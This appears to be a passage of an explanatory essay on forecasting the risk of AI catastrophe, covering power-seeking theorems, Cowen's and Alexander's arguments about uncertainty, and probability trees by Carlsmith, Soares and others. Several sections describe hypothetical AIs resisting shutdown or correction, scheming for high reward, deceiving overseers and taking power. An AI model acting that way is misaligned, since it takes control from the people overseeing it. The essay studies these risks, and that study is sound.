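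Defenders of the argument from power-seeking give several reasons why an AI that seeks to keep its options open might also disempower people. Bostrom argued that an AI calculating the digits of pi would have reason to eliminate potential threats and acquire unlimited resources, and that people could be a threat and are certainly a resource. Tarsney notes that agents don't always compete for power. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, they all have complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it, so seeking power means taking some from them. Tarsney leaves it to future work to establish when this happens. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that training could reinforce the goals behind power-seeking, because a scheming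 AI would earn high rewards.

These replies suggest that catastrophe is a real possibility, but they rely on assumptions about the AI's goals and circumstances that don't come from the theorems. Tarsney makes the better point that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad has shown that the theorems don't establish that catastrophe is likely, but people could have good reason to take precautions even if it is unlikely.

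### If an AI's goals aren't a random draw

Developers train AI systems for particular purposes, so the systems' goals may be nothing like a random draw. If so, 3/4 is the wrong probability for choosing the second door. If training gives an AI a 90% chance of preferring A, it has only a 10% chance of choosing the second door, however many outcomes are behind it.

Thorstad illustrates this with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among them would favor a crime. But the longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his genes and upbringing, which don't assign values at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought that finding one that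 doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking might still be hard.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that training does not fully determine how an AI behaves in new situations. Suppose an AI never faced the possibility of shutdown during training but does afterward. You can take a reward function that favors shutdown and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the AI could keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well but favors staying on. Under their assumptions, the results about power therefore still apply to trained agents.

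This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will accept shutdown just because it behaved well in training. But to turn it into a probability, you have to assume that training is about equally likely to produce either version, which is doubtful. Countless stranger aims also fitted the training of the AI that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin, and it learned none of them.

The prediction in the second row of Tarsney's table is the least affected by this doubt. If a position really is better in every direction, an agent that cares only about the final outcome will choose it whatever its goals are, so it doesn't matter how training selected those goals. You can also make predictions from what you know about a system's purpose. For example, an AI that tries to complete long projects has a reason to avoid interruptions, and you can work that out without counting possible goals.

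### If the tendency is real but limited

If instead an AI's goals really are drawn at random, you could expect it to accept free information, to keep its options open when doing so sacrifices little, and often to prefer staying on to being shut down. These predictions are a good reason for developers to test how a system responds to shutdown before they release it. But they don't establish that the AI would disempower humanity, since that might be difficult, dangerous or unnecessary for its goals.

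Predictions of a takeover are much stronger if the AI could easily gain near-absolute power and has poor prospects without it. An AI that could take control at almost no risk would need only a slight preference for control to try, while one with many capable rivals would need a much stronger preference, and its best plan might be to cooperate with people. Predicting a takeover therefore requires knowing how the AI's abilities compare with everyone else's, as well as what it wants.

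Even if you could reliably predict that an AI would take power, you wouldn't know how good the result would be. Tarsney points out that AIs' values could be close enough to ours that any power they gained would be benign. An AI whose goal was to cure diseases and one whose goal was to make paperclips might both start by acquiring the same computers, and for a while you might not be able to tell them apart.

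## Whether uncertainty is a reason for pessimism, optimism or neither

Nobody knows yet what a superintelligence would want or how its abilities would compare with everyone else's. Some people find this uncertainty frightening, while others think it is a reason to worry less. The best-known argument for worrying less comes from the economist Cowen, who doubts that the danger justifies drastic action.

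### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical technology. When the printing press appeared, no one had any real idea what it would change. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People were no better at foreseeing the effects of fossil fuels or fire. Cowen would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

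He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He considers existential risk from AI a distant possibility, but says the same of every other future anyone might imagine.

Cowen also argues that people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they study and talk about the question, even if they haven't learned anything about the future. His explanation is that it is easier to destroy than to create, so it's easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society would hold together after a huge change.

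Finally, Cowen argues that the world will not stay as it is. Most living Americans have known only relative safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they do about AI. He therefore asks whether people will at least get something in return for the upheaval. He expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks. He also prefers American leadership in AI to Chinese leadership and sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

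The best part of this argument is that if you know as little about a future without AI as about a future with it, your ignorance is no reason to prefer either, and the benefits you can foresee might decide the choice. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a similar argument that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", since going without superintelligence is dangerous too. But people know more about a future without superintelligence, because they have lived without it for thousands of years. And even if upheaval is coming anyway, developing AI more slowly might still be safer than developing it fast.

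Cowen's point about storytelling is weaker than it looks. He is right that being easy to tell doesn't make a story more likely to come true. But he says stories of destruction are easy to tell because destruction really is easier than creation, and that is a reason to expect more of it unless something prevents it. A car crash is much easier to describe than the workings of an engine, yet most car journeys end safely because drivers and engineers work hard to avoid crashes. So forecasters need to know who would be working to hold society together after superintelligence arrived, and whether they would be any good at it.

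### What Cowen has said since

In May 2023, Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that in about 20 years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. Epidemics and climate change have models that people can test against data. One reader who replied to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* had built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought that any model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

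The second reader's objection fits Cowen's agnosticism better than Cowen's request for a model does. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, equations won't change that. But if a good model could change his mind, the future must be at least partly predictable, and he would have to consider arguments about it one by one.

According to the Cato Institute, Cowen has signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published in The Free Press in March 2026, he argued that the government shouldn't slow AI development because America's enemies won't slow theirs.

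Cowen has also questioned whether worried people believe what they say. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests that they spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, which pay off if share prices fall far enough. He thinks that in many or most of the bad scenarios, an earlier catastrophe would let them cash in, and that people who don't buy the options must sense that "it really won’t be that bad after all". The post quotes the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks that betting against the market would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replies that people can own shares and buy the options as insurance.

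Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. The options in Cowen's test would show whether someone expects a crash long enough before a disaster to enjoy the money. Someone could think extinction fairly likely without expecting that, so the test is not a good measure of how worried people are.

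### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's original post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he thought things would probably be fine, but he objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to think so.

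He had trouble working out the best version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. He tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

The first version relies on a track record that doesn't cover cases like advanced AI. The reasoning is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume AI won't either unless someone has strong evidence that it will. But no alien starship has ever killed humanity, and it would still be foolish to relax if one arrived, because there is no record of what happens when one does.

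Alexander's second version is that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists who want to study us, missionaries, or traders looking for uranium, or they might be long dead. If you list a hundred possibilities and one of them is "the aliens kill all humans", you might give it a 1% chance. But you could then halve that estimate by thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities, such as aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years. This argument makes the mistake of setting probabilities by counting the categories in a partition, this time in support of optimism.

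The remaining version is that a danger has no chance of happening until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. A reader of Astral Codex Ten uses the name "null hypothesis football" for disputes in which one side assumes AI is safe until somebody shows that it's dangerous, the other assumes the opposite, and each asks the other for proof.

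People can make a similar mistake about how far AI will progress. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) responds to the psychologist's repeated doubts that AI would get much smarter. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen at any particular point, such as just below human ability. If you don't know where progress will stop, you can't count on it stopping before AI becomes dangerous.

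Alexander is right about all three versions, and the second seems close to what Cowen meant when he called every possibility distant. But Cowen concluded that people should go ahead with AI, not that AI will be fine. His conclusion also depends on his claims about China, the benefits of AI and the end of a stable era, which Alexander's reply hardly discusses. Those claims could be right even if Cowen is wrong to infer a low risk from ignorance.

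### Past inventions and past species

When something has never happened before, you can look at how often similar things have ended badly. The group of similar cases is called a reference class, and for AI the answer depends almost entirely on which one you pick. Alexander gives two examples:

- **Inventions:** there have been perhaps a hundred major ones since agriculture, and none has killed everyone, so the risk is about 0%.
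- **Successor species:** about a dozen times, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Australopithecus* did to *Homo habilis*. By Alexander's account, the new species wiped out the old one every time, so the risk is about 100%.

He wasn't seriously defending the second figure. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

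Both records are less clear than they look from the numbers. Anyone who counts past inventions will find that none killed everyone, because otherwise nobody would be left to count. Near misses would be more informative, and the history of nuclear weapons includes several. As for species, fossils show that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both lived in East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows why *Homo habilis* died out.

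Each class also leaves out something important about AI. Printing presses don't make plans, and *Australopithecus* didn't design its successors or test them before releasing them. Settling how much these differences matter would require arguing about AI itself, which using a reference class was supposed to avoid.

The economist Noah Smith objects on Noahpinion that many technologies could be said to risk unforeseen catastrophe. Video games, for instance, might entrance people so much that they stop having children. He argues that a civilization that gave in to every such fear would never invent anything. This is a good objection to anyone whose only argument is that AI might have terrible effects nobody has thought of, but it doesn't work against people who can explain why AI is different. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they are more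 enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. They single out smarter-than-human AI because other technologies don't think for themselves or plot ways to escape.

Some people start from other people's opinions. Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, starts from 13%, a figure from the prediction site Manifold. He ignores long lists of arguments because he could easily write one just as long for the other side. He summarizes the shorter arguments as "powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so AI could doom us all" and counts them together as one bit of evidence.

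One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A probability of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, which double to 26 to 87, or 23%. (Zoellner says 30%, apparently because he read the new odds, about 0.3 to 1, as a probability.) Someone who started at 50% and found the arguments equally weak would end up at 67%. One reader put his base rate at about 50% because no species has ever designed something smarter than itself, so there are no relevant cases. He agreed with Zoellner that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival. If both are right about the arguments, nearly all of their disagreement comes from their starting probabilities.

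### Projects that succeed or fail by default

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), Lauro Langosco thinks that people who argue about uncertainty are really arguing about whether AGI is a project that succeeds by default or one that fails by default. Modern flights succeed by default, because an accident usually takes several independent failures, such as bad weather, a communication problem and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. A new computer program usually fails by default, because it has several bugs and any one of them can crash it.

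According to Langosco, failure is the default when people try something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built. He thinks building superhuman AI involves both.

Langosco describes a typical argument between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks disaster is likely because nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI or how to persuade everyone not to build one. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting the future, so she should lower her estimate. Langosco has heard this argument when Alice's estimate was about 10% and Bob's was 0.5%, and also when Alice's was 90% and Bob's was 10%. People being bad at prediction can't explain why 10% is too high in one conversation and reasonable in the other.

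Langosco thinks Bob should point to specific reasons for hope, such as a plausible way for countries to agree on a delay. If you ran a company's computer security and thought the system was almost certainly insecure, hearing that you didn't fully understand the system wouldn't reassure you. Langosco also mentions people who said in February 2020 that covid would very probably be a disaster. They got many details wrong but were right overall, because the details didn't matter much.

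The security example works because the ignorant people are the ones responsible for the system. Engineers who don't understand what they are protecting are more likely to leave holes in it. A bystander's ignorance doesn't make the system less secure, and a bystander's doubt about their own forecast should usually make an extreme forecast less extreme, even if failure is the default.

For example, suppose a program has ten parts that must all work, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance that the program runs the first time is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the programmer is an expert, in which case each part has a 90% chance of working and the whole program has a 35% chance. The overall chance of success rises to about 3.6%. Doubt about the programmer has raised the estimate more than 30-fold, but you should still expect the program to fail. So Langosco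 is right that a reasonable amount of doubt can leave a pessimistic forecast mostly intact. It's less accurate to say that doubt is itself a reason for pessimism, unless the builders are the ones who are uncertain.

This all assumes failure is the default for AI. One of Langosco's readers objected that you can't know this without a model in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a more or less random and unfriendly goal, and skeptics reject that model. Another compared the debate to one about a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. In that comparison, skeptics think the chemical might be impossible to make or might not explode, not that the bomb would be easy to defuse. Langosco agreed that his distinction depends on a model and that his post alone shouldn't convince a skeptic that the risk is high.

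It also matters whether people get a second try. New rockets often blow up, but engineers study the wreckage and build better ones, and flying became safe in much the same way. If people can survive and learn from AI failures, early attempts could fail by default and later ones still succeed. Pessimists think that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. That is a claim about what a superintelligence could do, and the record of first attempts can't support it.

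Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* offers the kind of specific grounds for hope that Langosco asks for. It argues that a superintelligence would have to learn about the world by interacting with it, including with markets and societies that react to what it does. Markets and societies would constrain the AI because it couldn't predict them well enough to plan alone. This is a reason to expect a slower and less certain takeover. But the people opposing the AI would face the same uncertainty, probably with less ability to cope with it, so they wouldn't necessarily win.

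### What doubt about a model does to its forecast

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the reasoning that produced a probability is right at all. The simplest way to take it into account is to average two probabilities:

P = w × p(model) + (1 − w) × p(otherwise)

Here w is your probability that the model is right, p(model) is the probability the model gives, and p(otherwise), your fallback, is the probability you would give if you learned that the model was wrong.

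Langosco describes a line of reasoning that starts with a model giving a 99% chance of disaster and, after allowing for model uncertainty, ends with an estimate of 90%. One way to reach 90% is to be 80% sure of the model and have a fallback estimate of 54%, since 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%. An optimist might be equally sure of a model that gives 2% and have a fallback estimate of 30%, for a final estimate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The table shows how both final estimates change as confidence in the models falls.

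| Confidence in the model | Pessimist (model 99%, fallback 54%) | Optimist (model 2%, fallback 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 2% |
| 80% | 90% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 76.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 63% | 24.4% |
| 0% | 54% | 30% |

The same doubt lowers the pessimist's estimate and raises the optimist's. When both are 80% sure of their models, the models still account for nearly all of the gap between their estimates. But the fallback estimate determines which way doubt moves each of them and how far. Bob's claim that uncertainty should bring Alice's estimate down to almost zero therefore assumes that her fallback should be almost zero too. He could cite the record of past inventions to support that assumption, and she could cite the record of past species to dispute it.

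If Alice is 80% sure of a model that gives a probability of 99%, her estimate can't fall below 79%, even with a fallback of zero. To get it down to 1%, Bob has to persuade her that the model has only about a 1% chance of being right, so he needs to find something wrong with it.

Model uncertainty may raise an optimist's estimate of the risk by more than they realize. If your model gives a one in a million chance of disaster, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and in that case you would put the chance of disaster at 20%, your overall estimate is about 1%. That is 10,000 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

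Langosco also claims that once you estimate 30%, you don't need to trust your reasoning much more to reach 90%, because the usual risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero. The formula doesn't support this. If the fallback estimate is zero and the model's estimate is 99%, you need to be about 30% sure of the model to reach 30%, and about 91% sure to reach 90%. It's easy to go from thinking an argument might well be wrong to thinking it is probably right, but it's hard to be 91% sure of an argument about something unprecedented.

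Langosco might reply that he doesn't need to be so sure of his model, because his fallback estimate isn't zero. He says the model is almost certainly wrong, but that most of the ways it could be wrong would make things worse. If he gave it only a 10% chance of being right and had a fallback of 89%, his overall estimate would still be 90%. That estimate would depend almost entirely on the belief that most surprises are bad. The good surprises he can imagine, such as more regulation and faster progress in understanding how AI systems work, add up to about 10%.

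### Fifty-fifty

A probability of 50% seems like a natural fallback when you are totally uncertain, and Alexander recommends it. His example is "Are bloxors greeblic?" You don't know what either word means, so you have no more reason to say yes than no. He uses this against Cowen, arguing that anyone who gives a different estimate must know something, or think they do, and can't claim to be basing it on uncertainty alone.

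But this rule divides the possibilities into two categories and treats them as equally likely, which is close to what Alexander objected to when someone listed a hundred fates for the starship. If you apply it separately to "AI kills everyone", "people survive but lose control" and "people keep control", each gets a 50% chance, which is impossible because the three can't overlap and their probabilities add up to 150%. You could give each a third, but then the chance that AI kills everyone falls from 50% to 33% just because you divided survival into two categories, which is the same problem as with Bertrand's chords.

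Unlike with bloxors, people also know a fair amount about AI, so hardly anyone is in the position the rule is meant for.

A forecast of 50% can also mean very different things. An ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and because people have tossed millions of similar coins, you should still say 50% after it lands heads three times in a row. If you know nothing about a bent coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, the chance of heads on the first toss is again 50%, but after three heads in a row, the chance of a fourth is 80%. People who say 50% about AI because they have no idea should likewise expect to change their minds a lot as evidence comes in, while those who say it because they have studied strong arguments on both sides might change theirs much less.

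### Adding up the stories

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that you can't forecast the outcome of AI by weighing hopeful stories against frightening ones "like marbles on a scale", any more than you could forecast by weighing stories about eight purple whales. They imagine a reader who has heard many stories of both kinds, knows that the future is hard to predict, and settles on a medium probability of catastrophe, perhaps near 50%.

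Cowen would presumably agree that the number of frightening stories proves nothing. He thinks people should therefore stop arguing themselves into fear, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people should look at the arguments behind the stories. Their response is better, because even if both gloomy and cheerful stories are bad evidence, people still have to form a view. However, Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss hopeful stories just for being specific, since any detailed story about disaster is specific too. To give the gloomy stories more weight, they need their argument that developers are aiming badly at a small target.

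They add that even someone who gave up on estimating the odds and said "maybe it's fifty-fifty" would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. This seems right, since few people would accept even odds of extinction in return for faster progress. But the argument would only help someone who had a good reason for choosing 50%.

### Declining to give a number

In his post, Cowen calls existential risk from AI "distant" but gives no probability, which makes his claim hard to dispute. Alexander complains that "distant" could mean 33%, 5 to 10% or 1%, and that the word lets Cowen admit the risk isn't zero while implying that nobody needs to worry about it.

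Refusing to give a number can be honest. If your estimate would move between 5% and 40% depending on which reference class you read about last, writing down "20%" would make your opinion look firmer than it is. Giving the whole range instead would at least show others how unsure you are.

But recommending a course of action implies a judgment about the risk, even if you don't state one. Suppose extinction would be nine times as bad as a successful superintelligence would be good, and waiting would leave things about as they are. Going ahead is then worth it only if the chance of extinction is below 10%. If you think, like Cowen, that waiting would itself be harmful, you can accept a higher risk. If waiting would be as bad as success would be good, the limit rises to 20%. These values are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. But whatever values you choose, if you recommend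 going ahead on the basis of expected harms and benefits, you are assuming the risk is below some limit, and you need a reason to think it is.

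## Breaking the future into steps and branches

To argue that the risk of an AI disaster is below some limit, you need a way to estimate it. "How likely is AI to end in disaster?" is too big a question for most people to answer directly. They may have more sensible opinions about smaller questions, such as whether anyone will build superintelligence this century and whether people could still correct its mistakes. Forecasters therefore often estimate a probability for each smaller question and combine them.

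This takes two rules. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The chance that superintelligence arrives and then kills everyone is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. If two things can't both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances. Longer calculations usually need both rules. People often draw them as a tree, in which each question is a fork and each path from the trunk to the tip of a branch is one way the future could go.

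### A tree with four forks

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drew a tree for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It has four forks, each with its own probability:

- **Arrival (p₁):** transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- **Takeover (p₂):** if it arrives, it starts making the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
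- **Misalignment (p₃):** if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- **Failure to correct (p₄):** if its goals are good at first, it doesn't change them when something turns out to be wrong.

As an example of the last fork, they imagine that rapid economic growth causes severe climate change and the AI resists changing course.

Two paths lead to doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment. Either the AI is misaligned when it takes over, or it starts out with good goals and fails to correct them later. These paths can't both happen, so you add them:

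p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first path has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. If they are 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the paths have chances of about 25% and 23%, for a total of 48%.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four forks, so they worked backwards, choosing values that roughly reproduce the overall estimates of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Geoffrey Hinton (50%). They warn that these inputs are only illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to Bengio or Hinton. The tree therefore shows one set of beliefs that could lead someone to each estimate, but it isn't evidence for either one.

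Very different beliefs can produce almost the same p(doom). Inputs of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give 19.5%, while four inputs of 0.5 give 18.75%. In the first case, transformative AI is certain to arrive in the period, but there is a 70% chance that people stay in charge of it. In the second, there is a 50% chance that it does not arrive in the period at all. Two people with these views would agree about the size of the risk but disagree about most of the steps leading to it and about what to do.

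The table shows how many percentage points p(doom) falls if you lower one of the inputs by 0.1 and leave the others alone. The last row is Growiec and Prettner's illustration for Elon Musk's estimate of 10 to 20%.

| Inputs (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) | p(doom) | Lower p₁ | Lower p₂ | Lower p₃ | Lower p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.75% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 48% | 6.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
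| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

In the first two rows, arrival and takeover matter most. Both paths to doom require them, so halving the probability of either halves the total risk. In the first row, a 12.5% risk would remain even if developers could guarantee that the AI's goals would be good at the start, because an AI that passes that test can still fail the next one. The last row describes someone who is fairly sure that AI will take over and just as sure that its goals will be fine. The accuracy of that person's estimate depends mostly on whether they are right about the goals.

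The tree also leaves out any risk that doesn't involve an AI takeover, such as accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. It counts a takeover by a well-meaning AI as the best outcome, even though they expect any takeover to be irreversible. If you count permanent loss of human control as doom, whatever the AI's intentions, you only need the first two forks, and the totals rise from 18.75% to 25% and from 48% to 63%.

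### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is a single chain of six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
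|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
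| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from losing control of the world. But he thought things would look dire by then, since people would have failed to deal with plenty of earlier warnings.

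He thought the result was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

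In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Events since then have made the first two premises look much more likely to be true. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, whereas Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and companies are already competing to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both premises are set to 100% and his original numbers are kept for the rest, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about the third, fourth and fifth premises, which no one has yet been able to test on a system that powerful.

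### Why long chains give small numbers

An outcome tends to look unlikely when you put it at the end of a long chain of steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the chance of getting through all six is 1 in 64, or less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

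Trump's success surprised many people, so a low forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake. According to Arbital, the mistake was more likely in the later stages. By Silver's logic, a Trump who had survived four stages would have had only a 25% chance of surviving the last two. But anyone who had watched him survive four would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than they had thought.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people need to multiply conditional probabilities and often don't. This means estimating the probability of each step in a world where all the earlier steps have happened. Treating connected steps as independent can make the result far too low, as with the good future that needed fifty features.

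Carlsmith was aware of this problem and made his probabilities conditional, but he worried that people struggle to imagine that a premise is true and adjust their other beliefs enough. He also suspected that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, the chain has an 82% chance. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 80%, and so gives each step 80%, would put the chain at 11%.

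Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can still give a sound estimate. Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors could revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. If they were, and he hadn't left out any other route to success, only the accuracy of his numbers was still in question. Some outcomes do require many things to go right, and a forecaster who skips the steps can easily overlook that.

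Carlsmith checked his estimate by condensing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, but he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he may have chosen numbers that matched his earlier result.

### What has to go right

Soares thinks that most possible outcomes are disastrous and that survival depends on a long list of conditions. He disagrees with people who see catastrophe as the end of a long chain of steps. He has put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

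His conditions fall into three groups. The world has to give at least one careful organization enough time, and there has to be some workable plan for using AI to make things safe. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and do much of the work before they have a superhuman system to study. The organization that gets there first also has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, while keeping its technology from leaking. If each group had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, people would survive 12.5% of the time. (Soares doesn't give separate figures for them.)

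Soares anticipates the objection that he makes the same mistake as Silver. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than you would get by multiplying separate estimates, and adding more conditions can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, mainly because of how governments handled covid. His 90% depends much more on this judgment than on the length of his list.

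One reader objected that the whole picture might not apply, because AI progress could stall for decades, regulation could cripple it, or alignment could turn out to be easy. Another reader put the chance of a long stall below 5% and the chance of each of the other two below 10%. If the chances are 5%, 10% and 10%, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 23%. Disaster would still be the more likely result, but that would be too much doubt for someone who wanted to put its probability above 90%.

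Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how much luck people need. Carlsmith restated his argument as six things, any one of which would prevent the catastrophe he describes, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares thinks one piece of good luck usually isn't enough. For example, a laboratory might solve alignment and then lose the race to one that hadn't.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but their calculation is closer to Carlsmith's. They describe four ways in which humanity could last for the next few thousand years:

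- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying them.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a disaster has to get through all four. Its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Because these chances are multiplied, moderate disagreements about each layer lead to much larger disagreements about the total. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding when it is needed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%.

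Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% view is unreasonable because every layer has a serious weakness. AI has improved quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. A lasting ban would require the whole world to give up the benefits. Powerful AIs would compete with people for scarce resources and might resent people's plans to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, which is very demanding over thousands of years. A safety system with a 99.9% chance of working each year, independently of other years, would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

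Their main argument is that optimists need to be quite confident. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To put the chance of destruction below 5%, you must also think that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time if both plateaus failed. The arithmetic is sound, and skeptics now have a more specific claim to defend than that disaster stories are speculative. An optimist could still accept the 75%. Few people would now give a technical plateau a 50% chance, and removing that layer from the coin-flip version doubles the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 12.5%.

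Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a "cultural plateau fan", who gives the four layers chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The result is a 47.88% chance of destruction, the same figure that Growiec and Prettner's tree gives with the inputs they chose for Hinton. The two results don't confirm each other, because they are for different outcomes over different periods. *AI Survival Stories* doesn't count it as destruction if AIs take political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

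A person who has no idea about any of these questions might answer 50% to each, and the table shows the result.

| Whose questions | What disaster requires | Chance of disaster if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | All six premises are true | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | All four layers fail | 6.25% |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI arrives, takes over and is either misaligned or uncorrected | 18.75% |
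| Soares | At least one of the three groups of conditions fails | 87.5% |

The dates and definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap between 1.6% and 87.5%. If you answer 50% to everything, the way somebody divided the question again determines the result. This is why it helps to fill in more than one tree. If the totals clash, at least one of your answers is wrong, and you can go back and look for it.

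### Disaster without a catastrophe

A tree can also be wrong because it leaves out a branch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines how failures involving AI could spread until people can't recover. It considers three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilization, and the loss of human influence.

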